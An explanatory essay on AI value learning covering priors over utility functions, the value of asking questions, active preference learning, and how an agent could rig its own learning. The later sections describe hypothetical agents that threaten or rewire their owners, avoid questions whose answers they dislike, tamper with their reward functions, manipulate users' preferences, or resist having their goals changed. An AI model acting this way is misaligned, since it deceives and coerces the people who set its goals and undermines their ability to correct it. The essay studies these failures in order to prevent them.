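The success of simple theories in science gives some support to a simplicity prior over facts. Arbital argues that finding the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could therefore work out general relativity. If values have no simple core, an agent that handles many moral questions well may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

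A utility prior also affects what the agent tries to do while it is learning. Armstrong points out that the values an agent already has can affect its willingness to learn new ones. A mistaken prior over facts can have bad effects too, but it doesn't by itself change what the agent is trying to achieve.

Describing the prior as a set of probabilities can also obscure the choice of each candidate's scale, which acts like extra prior weight. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) combines the probability and the scale into one number, the candidate's loudness. Evidence about how often people have a particular preference could justify the probability, but justifying the loudness would also require a reason for the scale.

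A prior over goals needs less separate justification if the correct utility function is a fact about the world. For an agent that must follow the note in a sealed envelope, the prior probability of "tea" is simply the probability that the note says tea:

P(U) = Σ_w P(w) × P(U | w)

The simplicity penalty then applies to possible worlds w, not directly to utility functions. A simple world might contain people with very complicated values, so the intended function need not start with a 100-bit penalty relative to a crude proxy. This answers much of the complexity objection, provided the designers can write P(U | w), the rule that specifies the correct utility function in each world.

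The blog post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that almost the whole problem lies in this link between facts and preferences. The agent needs a joint prior over what people want and how they behave, and the post considers this prior essentially the same as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for.

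## Which evidence the agent chooses to collect

Evidence can correct a mistaken prior only if the agent collects it. A value learner's decision rule doesn't require it to find out what its designers want. The agent treats asking its owner a question like any other action, and asks only if the answer might improve its choices enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking.

This expected improvement is the value of information. For a question with possible answers e, it is

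VOI = Σ_e P(e) × max_a Ū(a | e) − max_a Ū(a)

Ū(a) is the utility of action a averaged over the candidate utility functions, using the agent's current weights. Ū(a | e) is the same average using the weights the agent will have after learning e.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the expected value of free information is never negative. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and traces the idea to two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. An agent that hears the answer to a question before acting can pick a different action for each answer, or always pick the action it would have chosen without asking, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better if there is any chance that the answer will change which action is best. In Cake or Death, asking raises the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 2.

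The proof assumes the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action by its new beliefs. It also assumes that getting the information doesn't change what the actions achieve. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. In Schwarz, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography but would enjoy the novel less after learning who the villain is. Similarly, a robot that asks its owner whether she would like a surprise party spoils the surprise.

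Other people can break the conditions too. Schwarz describes a reliable predictor who puts money in one of two boxes, depending on whether she expects you to look out of the window before choosing a box. If she expects you to look, she puts $1 in the black box. Otherwise she puts $2in the white box. You think both predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. Looking would convince you that she had foreseen it, so you would take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 on average by your present beliefs.

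A value learner's current probability for each candidate utility function must also equal the average of the probabilities it expects to assign to that candidate later. Bayesian updating guarantees this, but an agent that can distort the answers may violate it.

Good's theorem describes what the agent expects, given its own prior and likelihood. The agent that mistook a woman's habit for a preference would have expected every free observation to help, but each one on average made it more certain of the wrong candidate.

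### Refining values

Good's theorem takes the agent's options and their possible values as given. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a related theorem for an agent that hasn't yet thought through what it values. This agent refines an action by distinguishing two ways of doing it and deciding how good each one is.

Suppose a robot rates cooking dinner at 0.6, higher than its other options, but hasn't considered whether to cook with nuts or without. It expects that on reflection it will rate one version at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, but it doesn't know which. If it cooks without thinking, it is equally likely to make either version, so it gets 0.6 on average. If it thinks first, it can choose the version worth 0.8.

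London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available action always has a positive expected value under two main assumptions. The agent's present rating must equal the average rating it expects to give after reflection, and it must think that two versions of the action might differ in value. The agent must also be able to choose between the versions, and reflection itself must not lower utility. If each refinement does lower utility by a fixed amount, and the expected gains keep shrinking, the agent should stop when the next expected gain is smaller than that amount. In the dinner example, it shouldn't start if reflection would lower utility by more than 0.2.

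When a value learner asks which candidate utility function is correct, the answer changes the candidates' probabilities but not the list of actions. The answer has no value if the same action would be best under every possible answer. Refinement has strictly positive value because it adds finer actions to the list. London and Mohseni draw a similar contrast with Cyert and DeGroot's model.

London and Mohseni also extend the result to conflicts, where Good's theorem can fail because opponents react to what a player learns. For example, an arborist and a baker fighting over a rare orange may discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that refinement raises the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium of a simple zero-sum game, unless the players are sure that one side's gain will still be the other's loss.

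The theorem matters more for agents with limited time to think than for an idealized value learner, whose candidate utility functions already assign a utility to every complete history. But it doesn't show that refined values are closer to what the designers intended, because a robot with badly mistaken values would also expect to gain by refining them.

### A question that is never worth asking

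The agent from the scaling example gives probability 0.9 to U1, which favors act a, and 0.1 to U2, which favors act b. The right act is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Without asking, the agent does a, which has expected utility 0.9. With a perfect answer, it would always do the right act and get 1, so the answer is worth 0.1.

If asking reduces utility by 0.15, an agent that considers only its next decision doesn't ask. If taking action *a* gives no evidence about which candidate is correct, the agent faces the same decision next time and again doesn't ask. Its posterior stays at 0.9 forever, so by its own estimate there is a one-in-ten chance that it will do the wrong thing every time.

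Looking further ahead makes the answer more valuable, because the agent can use it repeatedly. If the agent makes this choice every day and discounts each day by a factor of 0.9, a perfect answer is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The agent would then give up 0.15 for the answer, but never 1.2.

An unreliable answer can have no value to the agent, even when asking is free. If the owner answers correctly 80% of the time, hearing "U2" raises U2's probability from 0.1 to only 0.31, so the agent still does a. A single answer has value only if the owner is right more than 90% of the time. Two independent answers at 80% are worth 0.028 together, because hearing "U2" twice would raise its probability to 0.64, enough to change the agent's action. An agent that considers only one question at a time would never ask the first, because one answer has no value by itself.

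The value of asking also depends on the prior. In the puppet example, a simplicity prior gave the intended utility function a probability of about 10^−30. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, finding out whether puppets count then raises expected utility by at most about 10^−30 for one decision. Almost any drawback to asking, even a second of delay, would outweigh that gain. The agent therefore has almost no reason to ask about puppets, because of the same mistaken prior that leads it to build them.

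### Differences that don't matter yet

Learning which candidate is correct has no immediate value to the agent if it wouldn't change the agent's choice among its present options. For example, the assistant that was unsure whether a bus passenger liked the coast or the tunnel had no reason to ask her before the tunnel closed, because walking was better than the bus whichever candidate was correct.

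After the closure, the bus is worth 2 under one candidate utility function and 0 under the other, while walking is worth 1.5. If the assistant thinks the two candidates are equally likely, it still prefers walking. But a perfect answer would raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 1.75, so the question, which was worth nothing the day before, is now worth 0.25.

A far-sighted assistant might ask earlier, but only if it foresaw that the tunnel might close. If it thought there was a 1% chance of this happening before the next trip, the answer would be worth 0.0025 for that trip. Waiting is sensible only if she will still be available to answer later and the assistant will realize that its options have changed.

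*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information relative to a particular decision problem. If the agent also faces a separate decision, the same answer can help with both, so it is worth at least as much as before. Adding an option to an existing decision can instead reduce the answer's value. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a third act worth 1 under both candidates would make the answer worthless.

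Observing people instead of asking them doesn't avoid the problem. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if all of a person's options share a feature, her choices may never reveal how much she cares about it. If every route to work crosses the same bridge, her choice of route can't show how much she dislikes bridges.

### Learning that stops too early

Economists call this kind of failure incomplete learning. They often study it with bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the chosen option. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop experimenting optimally with two prices can settle permanently on the worse one. In 1988 David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer analyzed a more general class of problems in which an optimal learner's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth.

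Suppose a robot cooks either soup or curry for its owner. She enjoys soup half the time. She enjoys curry 80% of the time if she is a curry lover and 20% of the time if she isn't. The robot starts out 60% sure that she is a curry lover, so it expects her to enjoy curry 56% of the time and cooks it. If she dislikes the first curry, the probability that she is a curry lover falls to 27%, and the chance that she will enjoy the next curry falls to 36%. A robot that considers only the next dinner will cook soup from then on.

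A more patient robot may try again, but it has the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, it will give up after two bad curries in a row. Even if she loves curry, there is a 4% chance that the first two will be bad. The robot will then never cook curry again, and it will never discover its mistake, because serving soup provides no evidence about whether she likes curry.

A value learner's position can be worse than a gambler's, since trying an action may not show it whether the result was any good.

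### Choosing tasks that reveal preferences

One remedy is to let the agent set up the situations in which it observes people. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh split a person's reward into lasting preferences, which the agent must learn, and a known reward for the current task. They show that an agent that chooses the tasks can learn the lasting preferences quickly.

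Suppose a woman values each place between −1 and 1, relative to a reference place worth 0. In each task she can stay where she is or move to the reference place, and the agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the place is worth at least 0.5 to her. The agent tries 0.75 next, and each choice halves the remaining range. The agent can test every place in the same task, so seven demonstrations are enough to find every value to within 0.01, however many places there are. As in Amin and Singh's earlier method, she must always act optimally, and the agent must see what she would do from every starting place.

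An agent usually can't choose its tasks so freely. In another version, the tasks arrive in any order, and the person demonstrates the right behavior whenever the agent's plan falls short by more than a tolerance ε. If the unknown preferences consist of d numbers, the agent can limit its total mistakes to the order of d² log(d/ε). It may never identify all the preferences, because some may never affect the tasks it gets. The guarantee is useful if each mistake does little harm and the person notices them all, since not knowing a preference does no harm until a task depends on it.

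### Asking about ambiguous cases

An agent could find the gaps that Soares wants it to ask about by using KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). The learner keeps all hypotheses that remain plausible given the data. It answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person.

A value learner could use the same rule for actions. It would ask about U1 and U2 even if asking carried a penalty of more than 0.1, because the best act differs between them. It wouldn't ask about the bus route until the tunnel closed. If it judged plausibility only by fit to the data, a tiny prior probability wouldn't stop it from asking about the puppets.

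The guarantees for KWIK learning require a correct hypothesis in the pool. Efficient methods exist only for simple pools, such as short lists or weighted sums of a few features. Taylor and colleagues report that one variant works despite some errors in the pool, but may need a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of features. With a very rich pool, almost any action will score badly under some plausible candidate, so the agent will ask all the time.

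Asking about borderline cases isn't enough to find a misunderstanding. An Arbital entry on ambiguous training data describes a tank detector that learned to detect brightness because the tanks were in the sunny photographs. The program might ask about random patterns of medium brightness. The user would say that none of them is a tank, and the program would conclude that tanks are very bright. It needed to identify "tank" and "bright" as two concepts that both fitted its data, and ask about a tank on a cloudy day. Christiano comments there that a moderately sophisticated system could probably predict how a person would classify such a picture, so the harder problem is getting it to care about the difference.

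### Rewarding information itself

Recent active preference learning methods mostly choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the utility function. *CRED* (2026) lists alternatives, such as choosing the question with the most regret at stake or the one on which several learned reward models disagree most, but uses information gain because that criterion measures uncertainty directly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies the same criterion to learned reward models.

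Information gain and the value of information can rank questions very differently.

| Question | Information gain | Value for the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| U1 or U2, with a perfect answer | 0.47 bits | 0.1 |
| U1 or U2, with an answer that is right 80% of the time | 0.10 bits | 0 |
| Coast or tunnel, while the tunnel is open | 1 bit | 0 |
| Coast or tunnel, after it closes | 1 bit | 0.25 |

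An agent that maximizes information gain would ask about the coast and the tunnel before it had any use for the answer. This could help if the tunnel later closed and nobody was available to ask. But it could also spend weeks asking about wind patterns, as Soares feared.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) shows that a much more accurate estimate of the reward can improve the policy only slightly. Its method designs environments as well as questions. In tests on ten simulated users, it reduced the error in the inferred reward by 84% in a grid world and 97% on street maps, compared with the best competing method. The accuracy of the resulting policy rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

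Designers can focus questions more closely on the decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare a limited number of pairs of patient outcomes, because their time is scarce. Its method picks the comparison expected to reveal the most about how much a treatment helps by the clinicians' standards, and ignores other details of their preferences.

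Another option is to add a bonus for learning to the agent's utility, so that it maximizes

expected utility + λ × expected information gain

With λ = 0.2 per bit, the agent values the perfect answer about U1 and U2 at 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.19, so it gives up 0.15 to get it. It loses 0.05 on average, measured by its original utility. It would also give up as much as 0.2 to learn about the bus route while the tunnel was still open.

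A Bayesian agent can't expect to gain more information than its initial uncertainty, so the bonus can't make it give up more than λ times that uncertainty in total expected utility. With λ = 0.2, this limit is 0.2 for two equally likely candidates and about 4 for a million, which could be a lot if each decision is worth at most 1. The agent might lose utility by bothering its owner, or by doing something she dislikes to see how she reacts.

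A bonus for gaining information does little for an agent that is confidently wrong. If the agent assigns the correct utility function a probability of 10^−30, it expects to gain only about 10^−28 bits from finding out whether that candidate is correct, so the bonus is negligible. Such an agent needs a reason to doubt its beliefs before it will choose useful questions.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) discusses robots that learn from imperfect demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might keep the arm away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot could then become confident that distance from people doesn't matter and waste its first questions correcting the error.

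One method uses the teacher's demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected, and a language model to judge which are irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the other features, sets a flat prior over the weights of the neglected ones, and concentrates the prior near zero for the irrelevant ones. The robot then chooses questions that maximize information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features. In simulations, this method scored 13% higher on average than standard active learning after five questions, and 30.8% higher in the best case.

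In a study with 12 people, the robot learned better when it used the corrected prior and when people were told which feature it was unsure about, and it learned best with both. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which a robot would have to infer in practice. In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, focusing the teacher's attention on it made performance peak after a few questions and then decline, because the answers revealed the teacher's preferences about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

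## How an agent can steer what it learns

An agent that chooses its own questions may also be able to influence the answers. In a footnote to his 2011 paper, Dewey wrote that a value learner can't purposefully raise or lower the probability of any candidate utility function as long as its probabilities obey the axioms of probability theory. If this held for every value learner, none would have a reason to push its programmers toward an easy goal.

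The footnote relies on the rule that a Bayesian agent's current probability for a candidate equals the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. In the notation of Dewey's decision rule, this is

Σ_h′ P1(h′ | h, a) × P2(U | h′) = P(U | h, a) = P(U | h)

The left side is the probability the agent expects to assign to U at the end of its life if it takes action a now. The right side doesn't contain a, so no action can change that expectation.

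The first equality holds if P1 and P2 come from one joint probability distribution over histories and correct utility functions. The second holds if the agent's actions don't affect which function is correct. The axioms guarantee neither, because they require only that P2 gives the candidates probabilities that add up to one for each history, which almost any rule can do.

Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. Under its P2, she chooses freely and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so if she picks coffee, the probability that she prefers it rises to 0.73. The robot could threaten her until she picks coffee, and it correctly predicts, using P1, that the threat would work whatever she prefers. The expected probability of the coffee candidate is 0.5 if the robot leaves her alone and 0.73 if it threatens her, so a robot that finds coffee easier to make has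 a reason to threaten her. Dewey's footnote doesn't apply here because P1 and P2 don't come from one joint distribution.

A rule can also look like learning when there is no hidden fact to learn. In the blog post *Learning and manipulating learning*, a coin lies on a rock, and you want to predict which side will be up in two hours. You start with a probability of one half for each side, visit the coin in an hour, and then believe whatever you last saw. This looks like updating a prior, but during the visit you can turn the coin heads up. An agent whose goal depended on the coin could choose its goal the same way.

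*Value learners & wireheading* offers a simple test for such designs, which is to work out whether the agent would raise its expected utility by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. An AI that only flags pictures of the digit 9 can fail this test if people update its utility function, because the button could make them give it one that is easier to satisfy.

### An answer the agent would rather not hear

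In Armstrong's Cake or Death example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can't predict which its programmer will say is correct, so it asks. In what Armstrong calls the sophisticated version, the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its weights still change only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, both candidate utility functions keep a weight of one half, and causing three deaths has an expected utility of 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask.

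This agent correctly judges each outcome by the weights it will have at the time, but those weights are wrong because they stay at one half even though the agent already knows what it would hear.

If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 3, so it would give up as much as 1.5 in utility to get the programmer to say it. An agent with a good model of people would have many ways to get the answer it wanted. Armstrong suggests that it might ask when they are tired, use leading questions, bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and answer its own question. It could also exploit people's tendency to judge similar cases differently. For example, many who would divert a runaway trolley toward one person to save several others wouldn't push someone in front of it.

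Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate u and every action a,

expected P(C(u)) after a = present P(C(u))

where C(u) again means that u is the correct utility function. The agent can still learn. In the original problem, asking moves the probability of the cake candidate to 0 or 1, but the two results are equally likely, so the average stays at one half. The sophisticated version breaks the condition because asking is certain to raise the probability from one half to 1. An agent that met the condition would have given "cake" a probability of 1 as soon as it could predict the answer.

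Statements that mix facts and values can get around this condition. Suppose only one of two things is valuable, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the one. It can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will be told which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easier thing, which is worth 1.5 on average. Then a reliable source offers to tell it that the harder thing is the valuable one. If the agent listens, it will make one of the harder thing, which is worth 1, so it refuses to listen.

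The problem is symmetric between cake and death, so the probability of each stays at one half whether or not the agent listens. What changes is the probability given a further fact. If cakes turn out to be easier, listening lowers the probability of the cake candidate from one half to zero. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact f:

expected P(C(u) | f) after a = present P(C(u) | f)

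If an agent meets this condition and can predict what the source will say, it already treats the harder thing as correct, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. It also has no reason to learn about its values except to make better decisions. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent, and he thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

The weaker condition also allows some extreme behavior. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* considers an agent that learns from people's answers and thinks two utility functions equally likely. The agent could build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other. It could also build one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite. Neither robot changes the expected probabilities. The stronger condition rules out both if f can be a fact such as "left alone, they would choose the first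 function". Given that fact, asking them normally would make the agent certain of the first function, but rewiring them wouldn't.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues turned these ideas into general definitions. They call any rule that gives a probability P2(R | h′) to each reward function R after each complete history h′ a learning process. If the agent follows policy π from history h onward, the reward function it expects to end up with is

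Σ_h′ P1(h′ | h, π) × [ Σ_R P2(R | h′) × R ]

This average of reward functions is itself a reward function. The process is riggable if the average depends on the agent's policy π, and unriggable otherwise.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires the environment μ to fix the probability of each reward function, so that the agent can learn about its goal only by learning which environment it is in:

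P2(R | h′) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h′)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no action can shift the agent's beliefs about the environment in a predictable direction.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who can ask either the mother or the father which career to pursue. Either parent's answer settles the question. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and being a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The same learning process can have any of the defined properties, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

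| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either one. But if they disagree and the child knows which career each one favors, the child chooses its own career when it chooses which parent to ask.

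When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask, but there is still no fixed fact about which career is correct. In one of the four possible worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is correct, so banking must be correct in every world where she says it, including this one. By the same reasoning about the father, being a doctor must also be correct in this world. Both can't be correct, so no assignment of careers to worlds produces the child's learning process.

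In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with medical trials. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has no effect on average, though it affects every individual. Similarly, in an unriggable process, the agent's actions have no average effect on the goal but may still change it in particular worlds. In an uninfluenceable process, they have no effect in any world.

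A small increase in an agent's abilities can make its learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns a reward for giving forum users access to a secret area if they know the password. At first the bot only checks what users type, and then its designers let it ask them for the password. The process is still uninfluenceable at that point, but a bot that can talk to users can also tell them the password and earn the reward for letting them in.

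Waiting for better evidence can cause the same trouble. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If it must immediately ask a random guard and adopt the answer as its goal, it is learning properly, although it will often learn the wrong thing. If it investigates until it is certain which guard is truthful and then asks him, it can manipulate the result. Suppose it is almost certain which guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and would find death easier to bring about. It can stop investigating just short of certainty, or take control of the guard and make him say "death".

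### Choosing the easier goal

An unriggable process can still let the agent reverse its goal. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and its reward function is supposed to favor that side. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two sides without changing which side it will play. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward when its own side fails to win, and it chooses to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

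Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same best policy.

The matching process can be strange. When all four pairs of parents' answers are equally likely, one solution assigns the reward function 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to the world where both parents say "banker", and 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker to the world where both say "doctor". If the parents disagree, it assigns 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother then averages over the two worlds consistent with her answer and gets the banker function.

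For the chess game, the matching process needs environments in which the same coin would land differently if the agent swapped its reward functions. The theorem means that the agent acts like one learning a fixed fact, but the fact may be one nobody had in mind, so the swap could still be harmful.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that an influenceable process is also less stable when the agent gets extra information. If the child who considers all four pairs equally likely overhears that the mother favors banking and the father medicine, the process becomes riggable. If a single hidden fact determined the same answer for both parents, the child could not overhear such a disagreement.

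A riggable learning process can make an agent choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. Asking her is worth 9 instead of 10 under the banker function and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor function, so it is worse under both. The child still asks her, because her answer selects the banker function and the child then gets 9, instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father.

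Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that, for any riggable process, changing only which reward function each piece of evidence supports can make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A particular riggable process may never cause this problem, but its safety then depends on which reward functions are in the pool.

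### The career example in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a simulated four-by-three grid. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money directly above it and a stethoscope directly below. It asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward function. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, collecting the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. Until the agent asks, it gives each function a probability of one half.

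The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose correct reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The counterfactual agent doesn't have to visit her if it can predict her answer. Both agents learned by trial and error, using Q-learning, and the researchers ran each setup 1,000 times. They judged both agents by the mother's answer.

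| What the agent believes | What the standard agent learns to do | Value by its own rule | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
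| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent walks over to hear it, because its rule gives the banker function full weight only after she says it. The detour loses 0.4 under both reward functions. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the agent avoids them, because half of the reward of 10 for the money, minus 0.1 for the turn, is worth more to it than anything it could earn as a doctor.

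When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father only because he is closer. If the parents disagree, it follows the wrong advice and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. This result depends on a setup that treats the mother's answer as correct; if the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent would score the full 5.2.

The best values can be calculated from the layout with simple arithmetic, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary trial-and-error learning finds these policies. The standard agent learned to avoid its parents without being programmed to do so.

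### Learning what people would have said

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general fix, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with a reward function in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, the learning process is uninfluenceable. If it is told to maximize whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. The fix is to tell it to maximize the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own function in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

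To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy π₀ and define

P(R | μ) = Σ_h′ P(h′ | π₀, μ) × P2(R | h′)

In each environment, the probability of R is the average probability it would have had if the agent had followed π₀. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so they can't change the correct answer.

The default policy now helps determine the goal. In the gridworld, if the default had been to go to the father, the father's answer would have been correct. Designers therefore need a default under which people would say what they really want. The agent also has to predict what would have happened under that default, even when it acts differently.

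*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers this repair alongside what it calls direct learning, in which the agent updates on people's feedback using a Bayesian likelihood for their intended reward function. It calls both methods uninfluenceable, but defines the word to mean that the expected result is the same whatever the agent does, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.

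The paper compares several agent designs in a gridworld. The agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles lets the agent change the reward function.

| Design | Best behavior by the agent's own standard |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it observes | Sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to 1 and collects both |
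| Judges future events by its current reward function, and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Learns directly, and knows that the user's correction is trustworthy | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Predicts what the reward function would have been if it had gone to the user and stayed there | Collects diamonds |

Direct learning depends heavily on the likelihood, which the designers have to supply. A likelihood that assumes Boltzmann-rational feedback doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with, as with the threatened tea drinker.

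The counterfactual method avoids this problem if the agent can learn how people revise its reward function, and if they would revise it the same way under the default policy. But an agent using this method may ignore a genuine correction. Suppose a robot breaks a vase, and its owner tells it never to go near the china again. If the default policy was to stay in a cupboard, she would not have given that instruction under that policy, so the robot has no reason to follow it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also warns that both methods can require a lot of computation.

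*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a simpler approximation. The agent predicts changes to its utility function using a model in which its actions don't affect those changes. The model doesn't have to be accurate, so the agent might know that it could bribe its owner and still plan as if a bribe wouldn't affect what it learned. The post calls this "a sort of weird doublethink" but likens it to how people treat moral information.

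### People the agent can still manipulate

An uninfluenceable learning process only prevents the agent's actions from influencing its goal. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a process that always assigns probability 1 to the same reward function, which measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that probability, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter concludes that designers need further constraints to stop the agent from using people's minds as a means to its ends.

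The objection is correct, though it concerns what the agent learned rather than how it learned it. A more direct problem is that even a well-designed learner has an incentive to seek information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more about her preferences. The agent wouldn't expect the interrogation to favor one candidate utility function over another, but would expect to know more afterwards.

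The definition of uninfluenceable also assumes that there is a fixed fact about what people want. Rohin Shah has argued that an assistance game avoids rigging because the game is defined to have a true reward function. Armstrong replies in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the machine still needs assumptions to connect human behavior with that function, and that these assumptions can make rigging possible again.

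The agent might also change what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study machines that serve someone whose preferences can change during the interaction. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one at 100. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction, judging each step by his preferences at that step, will show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead.

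One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare is close to the counterfactual repair. It scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing, so the system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please. But it also gives the system no incentive to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

Such a system can still do harm. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. Left alone, he would never try to become a poet and would keep the ambition. A system that scores outcomes by the preferences he would have if left alone would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

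Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that lets the system influence someone only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the rule only allows the system to do nothing. They find that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and suspect that no definitive answer exists. They assumed that the designers already knew every preference a person could have and how each one changes, so the difficulty isn't caused by a lack of data.

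### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2015) takes a different approach, letting people replace the agent's utility function while giving the agent no reason to prevent or encourage the change. He had already applied this idea to off switches, adjusting the agent's utilities so that a successful shutdown is worth as much to it as a failed one. Designers could instead try to make an agent ignore its off switch by convincing it that nobody will ever press the switch, but giving a very capable agent false beliefs could have unpredictable effects.

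For a change from utility function u to v, the agent's new utility function is

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

The first expectation cancels what the agent expects to achieve under v, and the second replaces it with what the agent would have achieved if it had kept u. To make the second expectation well defined, the signal to change passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it forever.

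Suppose a robot's goal is cleaning, which it expects to be worth 10, and its owner is about to switch it to cooking, which it expects to be worth 2. After the switch, its average utility is 2 − 2 + 10 = 10, the same as if she had not switched it. If it could persuade her to give it a goal worth 50, the average would be 50 − 50 + 10, which is still 10. The robot therefore has no reason to resist her or to influence her choice.

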